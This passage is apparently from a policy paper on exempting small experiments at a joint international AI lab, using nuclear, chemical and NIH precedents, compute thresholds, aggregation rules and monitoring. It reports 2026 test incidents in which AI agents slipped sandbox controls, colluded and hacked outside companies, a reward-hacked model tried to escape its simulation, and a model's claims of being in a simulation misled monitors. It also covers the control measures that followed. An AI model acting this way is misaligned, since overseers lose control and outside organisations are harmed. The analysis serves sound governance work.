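In its report, the IAEA concluded that the quantities were not significant but that the nature of the work and the failure to report it were "a matter of serious concern". Its Board of Governors, which represents member states, agreed. The Board also noted that there was no sign the experiments had continued and that the case showed the value of the Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2004).

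The 200 milligrams of enriched uranium were too little for a bomb and mattered mainly as evidence of a capability. A team that has reached 77 percent enrichment in a laboratory knows that its method works and what to improve. The missing reports also made the rest of South Korea's declarations harder to trust. The IAEA had to review two decades of work, and it could not confirm how much uranium metal the country had made because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. No operating records remained from the plutonium experiment.

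For a joint lab, the closest parallel to the South Korean case is the three-day fine-tuning job on 16 chips. The job would use very little computing, but it could show that a method for attacking software works, and staff could then repeat it on a larger scale. If a director approved it without telling the council, the member governments would be in South Korea's position, answering for work they didn't know about. The South Korean case also supports keeping logs of exempt work for many years, since questions may come long after the team has left.

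### Approval, notice and exemption in gene research

For nearly fifty years, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has had rules for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. The current rules are the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an organisation that receives NIH support for such research must apply them to all its projects of that kind, whoever pays for them.

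The NIH Guidelines come closer to a three-tier system of approval, notification and exemption for laboratory work than any rules for AI do. An Institutional Biosafety Committee at each institution reviews projects. UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* sets out the main classes of experiment for its researchers. A few experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it, require approval from both NIH and the committee. Section III-D lists experiments that need approval from the committee alone before they start, including much of the work with organisms that cause human disease. Under Section III-E, researchers register the experiment with the committee when they begin it. Section III-F covers exempt experiments, which researchers don't have to register.

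Committees still review the experiments that researchers register at the start, and can require changes while the work is under way. A few weeks of unreviewed work should do little harm, because everything in the class is suitable for the lowest level of containment. Section III-E is also the default class for experiments that the other sections don't mention, so researchers with an unusual low-risk project have to register it but can start before the committee reviews it. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises anyone unsure of the right category to register.

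Most exemptions depend on the kind of work, but some also limit its size and content. Routine cloning in K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, is generally exempt. The exemption doesn't apply if the culture exceeds 10 litres, if the DNA comes from especially dangerous organisms, or if the researchers are cloning genes for toxins that harm vertebrates. A joint lab could write its exemption for interpretability research in the same form, by naming a familiar kind of work, limiting the amount of computing and excluding a few subjects such as attacking software.

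Biosafety rules judge an organism's danger mainly by its risk group. Group 1 organisms don't normally make healthy adults ill, while Group 4 organisms cause severe disease that doctors often can't prevent or treat. Mass would be a poor measure because a researcher can grow a large culture from a few cells. Model weights are similar, since one leaked copy can be used to make thousands more.

### NIH plans to drop notice at the start

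NIH is now rewriting these rules. In 2025 it began requiring institutions to publish the minutes of committee meetings held from June of that year (University of Maine's *Biosafety*, 2025). In August 2026 it proposed a much larger change in its *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines, with comments due by 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final version for autumn 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after that version is published.

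The draft would require approval before any research within its scope begins, so none of it could start on notice alone. For lower-risk work, one committee member or a small group could give that approval. The Guidelines do not permit such delegated review, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). The delegated class would include minor changes to approved projects and work with unmodified Risk Group 2 organisms, genetically modified Risk Group 1 organisms or well-characterised cell lines. A reviewer could refer any case to the full committee. Members could not review their own projects, and the committee would be notified of each delegated approval when it was granted.

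The draft would remove some work from the system. It does not cover unmodified Group 1 organisms or genetically modified plants, although some plant experiments now need committee approval and others need notice. It might also bring other work in, because it applies to genetically modified organisms that pose a "known or potential risk to human health". An institution that read this phrase broadly might require approval for cloning that is now exempt.

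The draft would also make the default stricter. Research that fits no other category would go to the full committee before it could start, whereas the Guidelines require only registration at the start. An organism would not fall into Group 1 just because it was missing from the lists for Groups 2 to 4. If a new or emerging organism had no risk group and no recommended containment level, the committee would have to ask NIH. A researcher who can now begin work on the day of registration might wait longer for a delegate's approval, although NIH describes the draft as removing red tape for low-risk research. The draft sets no deadline for delegates to answer.

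Committees now need NIH's approval whenever they want to use a lower level of containment. Under the draft, NIH would decide the first request for a Group 3 or 4 organism and publish its decision, and committees could then approve later projects under the same conditions. Committees could decide requests for Group 2 organisms without NIH. A joint lab's council could handle new kinds of fine-tuning in a similar way, voting on the first project of each kind and letting management approve later ones that kept to the same conditions.

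The draft's method for assessing modified organisms would also suit fine-tuning. Reviewers would start from the risk of the parent organism and consider how the change might raise or lower it. For an organism built from several sources, they would initially assume that each genetic sequence works as it did in its original host. A reviewer at a joint lab could start from the council's last assessment of the parent model and assume, until tests showed otherwise, that training on software attacks would make it better at carrying them out.

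### Who can move the lines

| Regime | What it measures | Lightest treatment | Stricter treatment | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yearly production per facility, and purpose | No declaration or inspection below 100 grams | National approval, 180 days' notice and inspections | Member states |
| IAEA safeguards and Additional Protocol | Type and weight of material, and subject of research | No declaration of basic research without nuclear material | Yearly description of fuel-cycle research; detailed accounting for nuclear material | The Board for some limits and lists; individual states for the rest |
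| NIH Guidelines | Risk group and type of modification | No registration | Notice at the start, committee approval, or approval by NIH as well | NIH, after public comment |

The Convention's members can make technical changes to its annexes without a full treaty amendment. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change passes. Otherwise, the members decide together. This can still be slow. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, but the members' decision to add such agents to Schedule 1 took effect only in June 2020.

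The IAEA's Board can amend the protocol's lists of sensitive activities and equipment on the advice of an expert group, and changes take effect after four months. It cannot amend the definition of research in Article 18 this way, because that definition is in the main text. Changing the exclusion for basic research would presumably require the agreement of each state that has a protocol. For the limits on exempted material, the Board may specify "greater amounts" than those in the safeguards agreement, but the agreement does not let it specify smaller ones.

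NIH can change its rules without foreign governments' agreement because the rules are a condition of its funding. In August 2023 it proposed stricter treatment of gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population faster than ordinary inheritance, and it published the final changes in April 2024 (NIH, 2024). A joint lab's members are unlikely to let one agency change the rules alone, except perhaps in an emergency, as in the MIRI draft.

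Slow procedures for changing limits are less of a problem for chemicals and uranium because a gram of sarin is as dangerous now as it was in 1997. AI has no measure as stable as weight, and its thresholds may have to fall. A joint lab that copied the IAEA's power to raise limits, but had no power to lower them, would lack the power it is more likely to need.

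## How should a small experiment be measured?

A joint lab could define a small experiment by the FLOP in a single run, the total FLOP in a project, the number of chips in use, or the capability of the model the researchers are working on. Each measure exempts different projects. The table applies all four measures to five examples. It uses the MIRI draft's threshold of 10²² FLOP for both runs and project totals, and its threshold of 16 H100s for chips. For capability, it assumes that the council has judged last year's model able to attack software and wants a report of any work on it.

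| Project | FLOP per run | Total FLOP per project | Number of chips | Capability of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a toy model for one hour on 1,000 chips (3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP) | Exempt | Exempt | Reported | Exempt |
| Training a new model for two years on 16 chips (10²⁴ FLOP) | Reported | Reported | Exempt | Exempt |
| Ten linked runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP on 16 chips, starting from a weak model | Exempt | Reported | Exempt | Exempt |
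| Fine-tuning last year's model for three days on 16 chips (4 × 10²¹ FLOP) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Reported |
| Testing a new optimiser on a small model (10²⁰ FLOP) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

All four measures exempt the optimiser test, so only a rule about subjects or results would cover it. Each of the other projects is exempt under at least two measures.

### FLOP in a single run

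An engineer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the fraction of that speed they will average (utilisation) and the running time. Scher and colleagues assumed 50 percent utilisation when they estimated that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. An H100's top speed is about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At half that speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days.

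These times depend on the treaty's rule for counting operations. If the team used 16-bit numbers, the same chips would perform half as many operations a second and take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP. A rule that converted everything to 16-bit operations would let developers halve their reported total by switching to 8 bits. The MIRI draft avoids this by using the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

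Scher and colleagues, like Belfield, chose FLOP because developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also cite arms control as a precedent for numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for dispute than a ban on "large" tests would have. A FLOP limit has the same advantage, and engineers from rival governments can check the arithmetic.

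The main objection is that FLOP is only loosely related to danger. The research institute Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although its training compute had previously grown about a hundredfold with each full generation. Epoch AI expected the growth to resume, though perhaps not for long. It also noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) pointed out that inspectors could prove a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations without learning whether that limit addresses the policy concern.

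A very large run is still worth reviewing, since few are cheap or accidental. The objection is more serious for the exempt tier, where the council would rely on a low FLOP count as evidence that a run is harmless.

### Adding related runs together

Splitting the three-day fine-tuning job into three avoided the per-run limit, and a team with more chips could use the same method to train with far more compute. With 1,000 chips, it can complete a run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP in about two and a half hours, save the weights, and start another run from the saved copy. After ten runs, or a little over a day, it has used 9 × 10²² FLOP, nine times the limit, even though every run was exempt. The resulting model can be much the same as one from a single long run.

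The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which engineers train many versions of a model with different settings to find the best. A team would probably have to count all the versions together instead of splitting them into separate runs. But the definition does not make clear whether ten fine-tuning jobs in a row are one run or ten.

A joint lab could settle this with an aggregation rule such as the following:

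Before a run starts, management adds the run's planned FLOP to the FLOP of all related runs in the previous twelve months. If the total exceeds 10²² FLOP, the run needs a notice. Two runs are related if one starts from weights the other produced, if one trains on data the other's model generated, or if both belong to the same project. The count for a model returns to zero when the council assesses that model.

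Under this rule, the team could start its first run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP without a notice, but the second would need one because it would bring the total to 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. The rule's last sentence excludes the computing used to train the original model. Otherwise, a frontier model would be far over the limit when it finished training, and even a ten-minute adjustment in the following year would need a notice.

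It is hard to decide which runs are related. Suppose ten teams each copy last year's model and train a variant with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the lab keeps the best one. No variant starts from another's weights, so the runs are related only if the teams belong to the same project. Drafters could treat all runs that start from the same model as related, but that would affect teams with nothing else in common. If 50 teams each used 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP on the same model, every team after the twentieth would have to file a notice for a tiny run.

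The project test depends on what researchers choose to call a project. Developers often prepare for a large training run with experimental runs called "derisking runs". Epoch AI reasonably left these out when it estimated the cost of OpenAI's final training runs, because it wanted the cost of producing the released version. A governing council would probably want to include them, since they help developers prepare for a frontier run. But derisking runs may share no weights or data with the final run, in which case they would count only if management had registered them under the same project.

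Some connections between experiments don't appear in the logs. A researcher may learn from a failed run in March which settings to avoid in June, on a different model and in a different project, and no aggregation rule can count that knowledge.

How broadly the lab defines related runs should depend on what happens when their total exceeds the threshold. A broad definition that includes some unrelated runs does little harm if the team only has to send a short notice, but it could stop ordinary research if the project has to wait for a council vote. The lab could apply the weights test automatically, because its software can record the file from which each job started. Management would need the power to combine runs afterwards, in case a team had registered one project under several names.

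### How much computing goes to experiments

Experiments may be small individually, but together they use a large share of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs and serving users. It based this on media reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and its own estimates of the cost of the final training runs. It has since said that other AI labs show a similar pattern. In its comparison, final runs were also a small share of research and development compute spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

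These figures are shares of spending, so they do not translate directly into FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug code and restart failed jobs. Experiments also vary in size, and a derisking run may be large enough to need approval under any sensible rule. Even so, a council that reviewed only final training runs would probably miss most of the lab's research computing.

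A limit on each run also does not limit the total computing used by the exempt tier. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. One percent of that is enough for nine exempt runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP every day, or more than 3,000 a year. The council could cap the total computing available for exempt work each quarter and ask management to explain any increase. This would stop exempt work from taking up most of the lab's computing unnoticed, though it would not show which experiments mattered.

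### Counting chips

Managers can count chips more easily than FLOP, because the software that assigns jobs to chips already tracks how many each job uses. The MIRI draft sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster, and it treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work on the same job. Three unconnected servers with eight H100s each would therefore exceed the limit if they were in the same building. The location test is useful for finding secret clusters, but a joint lab might have all its chips in one building, so it would have to count the chips assigned to each job or project instead.

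The number of chips limits how fast a team can work, but not for how long. In the table, a rule based on chip count exempts a two-year run that reaches the MIRI draft's ban threshold but requires a report on an hour's work with a toy model. Measuring chip-hours instead avoids this problem. In 8-bit format, an H100 can perform at most about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a job of under 1,400 chip-hours cannot exceed 10²² FLOP, however efficient the code is. The lab could exempt such jobs without requiring FLOP estimates. The three-day fine-tuning job on 16 chips would use 1,152 chip-hours and qualify.

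Chip-hours include time when chips are idle, so badly written code would use up a team's allowance faster. The lab would also need to convert other chips into H100-equivalents, or each new generation would raise the limit without a vote.

Hardware can also limit the size of an exempt job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast links within each group and very slow links to chips outside it. The slow links can carry a model's text output but not the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. If a joint lab reserved such groups for exempt work, an exempt experiment would be hard to expand into a frontier run. But 128 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in less than a day, so the lab would still need a time limit.

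### The capability of the model

A limit based on a model's assessed capability doesn't require researchers to predict what their work will produce. The search for the adding circuit would be exempt because it uses an old, small model, while even a short fine-tuning job on a model that can attack software would need a report.

This measure depends on the quality of the assessments. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the science of evaluations is still in its early stages, and Baker and colleagues called existing tests of risks and protective measures limited. An assessment also describes the model before the project, and the project may change the model. One hypothetical rule in Baker and colleagues' report would require repeated tests at regular intervals of training compute or benchmark performance. A joint lab could similarly use capability to decide which models need watching and FLOP to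 decide when to test them again.

Measuring an experiment by its model's capability works poorly for new training methods, which researchers can test on a weak model. This measure would also cover a lot of harmless work, because researchers at a frontier lab will usually want to study the lab's newest and most capable model.

### How a fixed limit ages

A FLOP limit becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log 100 ÷ log *r* years to fall a hundredfold, such as from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²². That is about 4.2 years at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues took from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. It would be about 2.6 years at a sixfold rate and about 1.7 years at a sixteenfold rate.

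The threefold rate is an average of past progress, which has sometimes come in jumps, such as the invention of the transformer. Scher and colleagues worried more about jumps than about steady improvement, because governments would have little warning of them. Epoch AI's review of 2025 concluded that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, partly because open models that run on a personal computer are not far behind. This also suggests rapid change, but it doesn't give a comparable rate, because the hardware needed to use a model can fall faster than the computing needed to train one.

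The council could lower the limit on a schedule. Dividing it by three every year would take it from 10²² FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ after four years. But experiments are growing. If they grew as fast as frontier training runs, whose compute has doubled about every six months, a typical experiment would be four times larger after a year, while the limit would be three times lower. After two years, the limit would be 144 times lower relative to a typical experiment, and many routine jobs would need notices. The council would have to accept either more paperwork each year or more risk.

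Directly testing what the exempt tier can produce would be a better guide. Every few months, staff could use the best available methods to train a model with just under 10²² FLOP, then evaluate it. They could also test a sample of models from exempt projects. If the models had become worryingly capable, the council would have evidence for lowering the limit.

### Reinforcement learning and the use of trained models

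A training limit is based on the assumption that a model gains most of its ability while engineers adjust its weights. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This makes the computing harder to count, because producing the attempts can take a lot of it but does not change the weights.

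Suppose a team produces a million attempts on Monday and fine-tunes a model on the best ones on Tuesday. If the lab counts only Tuesday's job, the total omits much of the computing. The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, but a developer could argue that Monday's job was ordinary use of a finished model. A joint lab's aggregation rule would therefore also have to count the computing that produced the training data.

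People can also get more out of a model without further training by letting it work longer on each problem or running many copies at once. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of this with OpenAI's o-series models, which spend extra computing on reasoning before they answer. They warned that once using a trained model is enough to cause catastrophic harm, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. Scher and Thiergart also thought that international rules might eventually have to focus on the use of models or on post-training.

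Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If a joint lab ran a model on 1,000 chips for a week to search for software flaws, it would use 168,000 chip-hours and no training FLOP. A limit on training FLOP would exempt the job, even though it would use 120 times as much computing as a limit of 1,400 chip-hours would allow.

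### Detecting small jobs

Outsiders would struggle to enforce a limit as low as 10²² FLOP. Baker and colleagues restricted their study to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller jobs would require more precise methods and more intrusion into small clusters and even consumer hardware. Inspectors also tend to rely on samples and estimates, so a small violation can look like statistical noise. If sensors accounted for 99 percent of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 1 percent would equal the work of 1,000 chips, which can perform 10²² FLOP in under three hours.

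Baker and colleagues thought that monitoring built into chips, or attached to the links between them, might work even for small uses of a frontier model. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be less reliable, because a small job involves few people who could reveal it.

Finding hidden chips is harder still, since satellites mostly fail to detect sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cited a program by Joshua Clymer that identified data centres from satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The hundred H100s that fit in a container can reach 10²² FLOP in little more than a day. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips remain unaccounted for, and warned that governments could not rule out a deliberately hidden site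 with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A joint lab only has to check how its own chips are used, and it owns the records. Scher and Thiergart described compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors rerun some of the listed jobs to check the register, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Rival states need a data centre they both trust to rerun the jobs without leaking secrets. In a joint lab, a small cluster under the member governments' shared control could rerun them, although the governments would still have to agree on who may see the code.

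Commercial cloud providers already collect much of the necessary information. Ansari noted that they record chip-hours, chip types, network layouts and power use for billing and for managing their services. The main gap is that each company sees only the activity on its own chips, so a customer can avoid a limit by dividing work between providers. Ansari also described a proposal to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a limit, without reading the customer's data or code. A joint lab could use the same method to warn a team when it had used half its exempt allowance.

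The lab could also read FLOP counts directly from its chips, since H100s already have counters for this. But their makers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considered them weak against deliberate falsification. Staff who control the chips' software could alter the readings. Member governments would therefore need their own copy of the logs and the right to rerun a random selection of jobs.

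The logs also cover only work done in the joint lab. Under Forethought's plan, the project would hire AI companies that might have many chips of their own, and member governments may have national laboratories. A team could run part of an experiment on these outside chips and report only the part it ran in the joint lab. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require contractors and national laboratories to log any work that uses the joint lab's models, code or data, and to include it in the project's total.

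## Can evaluations and interpretability work be exempted by type?

A treaty could exempt evaluations and interpretability work of any size, which would avoid the trouble of measuring small experiments. The MIRI draft includes an optional exemption for safety evaluations, which would do part of this. The case for such an exemption is strong, but a project's purpose doesn't reliably predict what happens during it. In 2026, four leading AI companies disclosed or confirmed that models had entered other organisations' computers during tests.

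### Why governments might leave this work alone

Evaluations and interpretability work both find dangers that a developer would otherwise miss. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, credits government testers in the United States and Britain with materially improving the security of its systems. Interpretability can sometimes add what other methods can't. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use automated monitors to search this text for signs of trouble. When Anthropic studied an attack on outside systems by its model Claude Mythos 5, it found that its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the case, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Analysis of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence, which the text alone could not have provided, that its written statements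 were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

Waiting for approval would discourage such work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The investigators agreed the terms on 29 July, worked at OpenAI on three visits, and published on 26 August. The later visits let them pursue questions and gaps that their earlier drafts had raised. If they had needed approval from a joint lab's council that met quarterly, they would probably still have been waiting for its first vote by the publication date.

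A government with a veto could also use it to suppress bad news. A member that wanted to release a model early could vote against a test likely to cause delay. A member that hoped to use the model for spying could vote against a test that would reveal the model's hacking ability to the others. No joint lab exists, so there is no record of how often this would happen, and the nearest evidence is slight. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department announced on 5 May that the three companies would hand over new models for testing, and that it had removed the details from its website by 11 May. The page described agreements but included no test results.

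These arguments justify exempting this work from a veto, but not letting the lab hide its tests from the governments, because management could then suppress bad news as easily as a member could. They also don't justify lighter security while a test is running.

### How a test can make a model more dangerous

The simplest evaluations, in which staff give a model a set of questions and score the answers, are about as risky as ordinary use. But developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block them, so testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past these protections. To find out, they switch off the filters, give the model tools such as a command line, and let it work for a long time. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, each test run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

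Sometimes testers also train the model further. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing the task. Anthropic's staff suspected that reward hacking had contributed to the company's incidents. To test this, they deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training exercises that allowed cheating. They then put it through simulated hacking tests, in which another model invented the result of every action so that nothing could reach a real computer.

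The retrained model tried to escape its simulated environment and attacked simulated outside companies. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when it expected a grader to reward this. The model had not misbehaved as much before the extra training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This was useful safety research, and an exemption for evaluations might well have covered it. But it left Anthropic holding the weights of a model far more prone to cause harm than the ones it sells, and a thief who copied those weights could have run the model outside the simulation.

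### What happened during tests in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and a research model it never intended to release was mainly responsible. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was.

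Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, from January, and searched about 481 million records of model activity without finding another as severe. In all four cases the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took actions the testers had not authorised.

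Meta said in early August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent firm that tests its models. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Google said the model had stopped in each case. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage.

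### What the companies changed

OpenAI set up more isolated test environments and put more barriers between risky work and the internet. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in every test or reinforcement-learning run where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If the most serious kind of alert sounds, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and clarified who may stop a run and who may restart it. This account of the changes is OpenAI's own. Wijk and colleagues did not assess them because they were outside the scope of the investigation.

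Anthropic paused outside partners' hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now follow a list of practices. They should cut off the internet by default, check the configuration before every evaluation, look for weaknesses in the environment, and state in the instructions which targets are off limits. Anthropic also asked them to confirm that each task can be solved, since agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. OpenAI had found the same pattern. During the attack, 93 percent of the tasks its agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

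Less is known about Meta and Google. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, the NPR journalist Huo (2026) described Meta's announcement that it was investigating as a "very brief and vague statement". In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about the company's governance for authorising reduced safeguards during tests, which a joint lab would also have to settle. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying it had fixed all known problems on its side, but mentions no change at Google.

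Before the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had in effect exempted evaluations from their closest supervision. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that went wrong. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its security and later conceded that "what this work missed was evaluations". It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but usually only checked a sample of records afterwards.

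A vote in a governing council would probably not have prevented any of this. Delegates would have read that the models had no internet access, as the companies themselves believed. Someone with the authority to inspect the connection before the run and stop the test during it would have been more useful. The British case also suggests that giving the tests to a government agency would not remove the danger. The incidents are a good argument for compulsory safety conditions on tests, but they give little reason to make testers wait for governments' consent.

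### How much computing interpretability uses

Interpretability research seems to have no comparable record of accidents. The search for the adding circuit would also use almost no computing, but some interpretability projects are as large as training runs. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the company's Gemma 2 models, whose weights were already public, on a great deal of text. They stored about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal activity and trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers can look for the meaning of each feature, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern.

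The project used more than 20 percent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. That is roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, about six times the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval. But if the total is divided among 400 autoencoders, each accounts for about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the threshold. Whether a FLOP limit applied to the project would therefore depend on how the computing was added up, and neither result would have much to do with danger. Anyone could already download the models, the research left them unchanged, and an autoencoder can't write code or attack a network.

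Interpretability projects are getting larger. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as its predecessor, and training more than a trillion parameters. Jobs run under an unlimited exemption could therefore use a noticeable share of a joint lab's chips, and the lab would need to log and spot-check them like other exempt work.

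### Does interpretability also speed up AI development?

Researchers have argued for years about whether understanding models helps people build stronger ones. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI supported interpretability research but urged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance AI capabilities.

At least one such finding has been put to use. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", small mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues set out to build language models without attention, the computationally demanding part of a transformer that relates each word to the others. They used a simple task based on induction heads to find out what existing alternatives to attention lacked, then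 designed a new component that could do the task. The component came close to a transformer's performance on ordinary text.

Defenders of open research reply that such cases are rare. Most progress comes from more computing, more data and trial and error, and engineers can often improve a design without knowing why it works. Defenders also argue that methods for detecting deception or hidden goals will be needed however fast AI advances, so holding back the research could do more harm than its side effects. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there was no general answer. They recommended that researchers first share the findings most likely to increase capabilities with a small trusted group, and publish the rest widely.

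This debate is mainly about publication, and things would be different inside a joint lab. Member governments would want the lab's models to improve, so they would welcome a useful by-product of interpretability work unless one member or contractor kept it for itself. Requiring approval beforehand would do little to prevent that, because nobody knows what a study will find before it starts. A joint lab might require researchers to report surprising results from small experiments on algorithms, and that rule would suit interpretability work too.

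### Safety research by autonomous agents

Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is even harder to sort into these categories because AI agents now do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents proposed training methods and data and used them to post-train models, aiming to improve scores on several safety tests at once while largely preserving general ability. The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a test the researchers had held back.

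Anthropic acknowledged that the failures were narrower than those in its real products and that the researchers had checked only a limited set of abilities for damage. It also had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive further reinforcement learning. In an earlier project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

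A joint lab could reasonably describe either project as safety research, but both would involve capable agents choosing their own experiments and repeatedly changing models' weights. By changing the tests, someone could presumably use the same set-up to pursue any goal that a test can score, including better attacks on software. An exemption for safety research would cover the system and leave the choice of tests to the team.

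Research that trains no models can still run capable ones on a large scale. Anthropic checked its 481 million records by filtering them automatically and having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, mostly because agents had to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They described these agents as often unreliable. Neither project's use of models for this work would count toward a limit on training FLOP.

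### Four conditions instead of a label

A joint lab could ask, instead of relying on the label, which model the work uses, whether that model can reach anything outside, whether the work changes the model's parameters, and who holds the results. Staff can answer most of these questions before a project starts without predicting its findings.

The choice of model matters because it limits how much harm a test can do. OpenAI now applies its monitoring rule according to the capability of the model under test. A joint lab could list the models that its council has assessed and considers safe for unsupervised use. The list would have to specify the version, since a model may be much more dangerous with its filters switched off. It would normally include old and small models, such as the one in the search for the adding circuit.

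Isolation is hard to establish. OpenAI had tested its environment, but the agents still needed to install software, and the service that supplied it became their route to the internet and to each other. Anthropic said it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. An exemption should therefore require a recent check by someone outside the project team, covering connections between agents as well as to the internet. Hacking tests that need a live connection to be realistic would not be exempt, and the lab could allow them only with someone watching who can stop the run.

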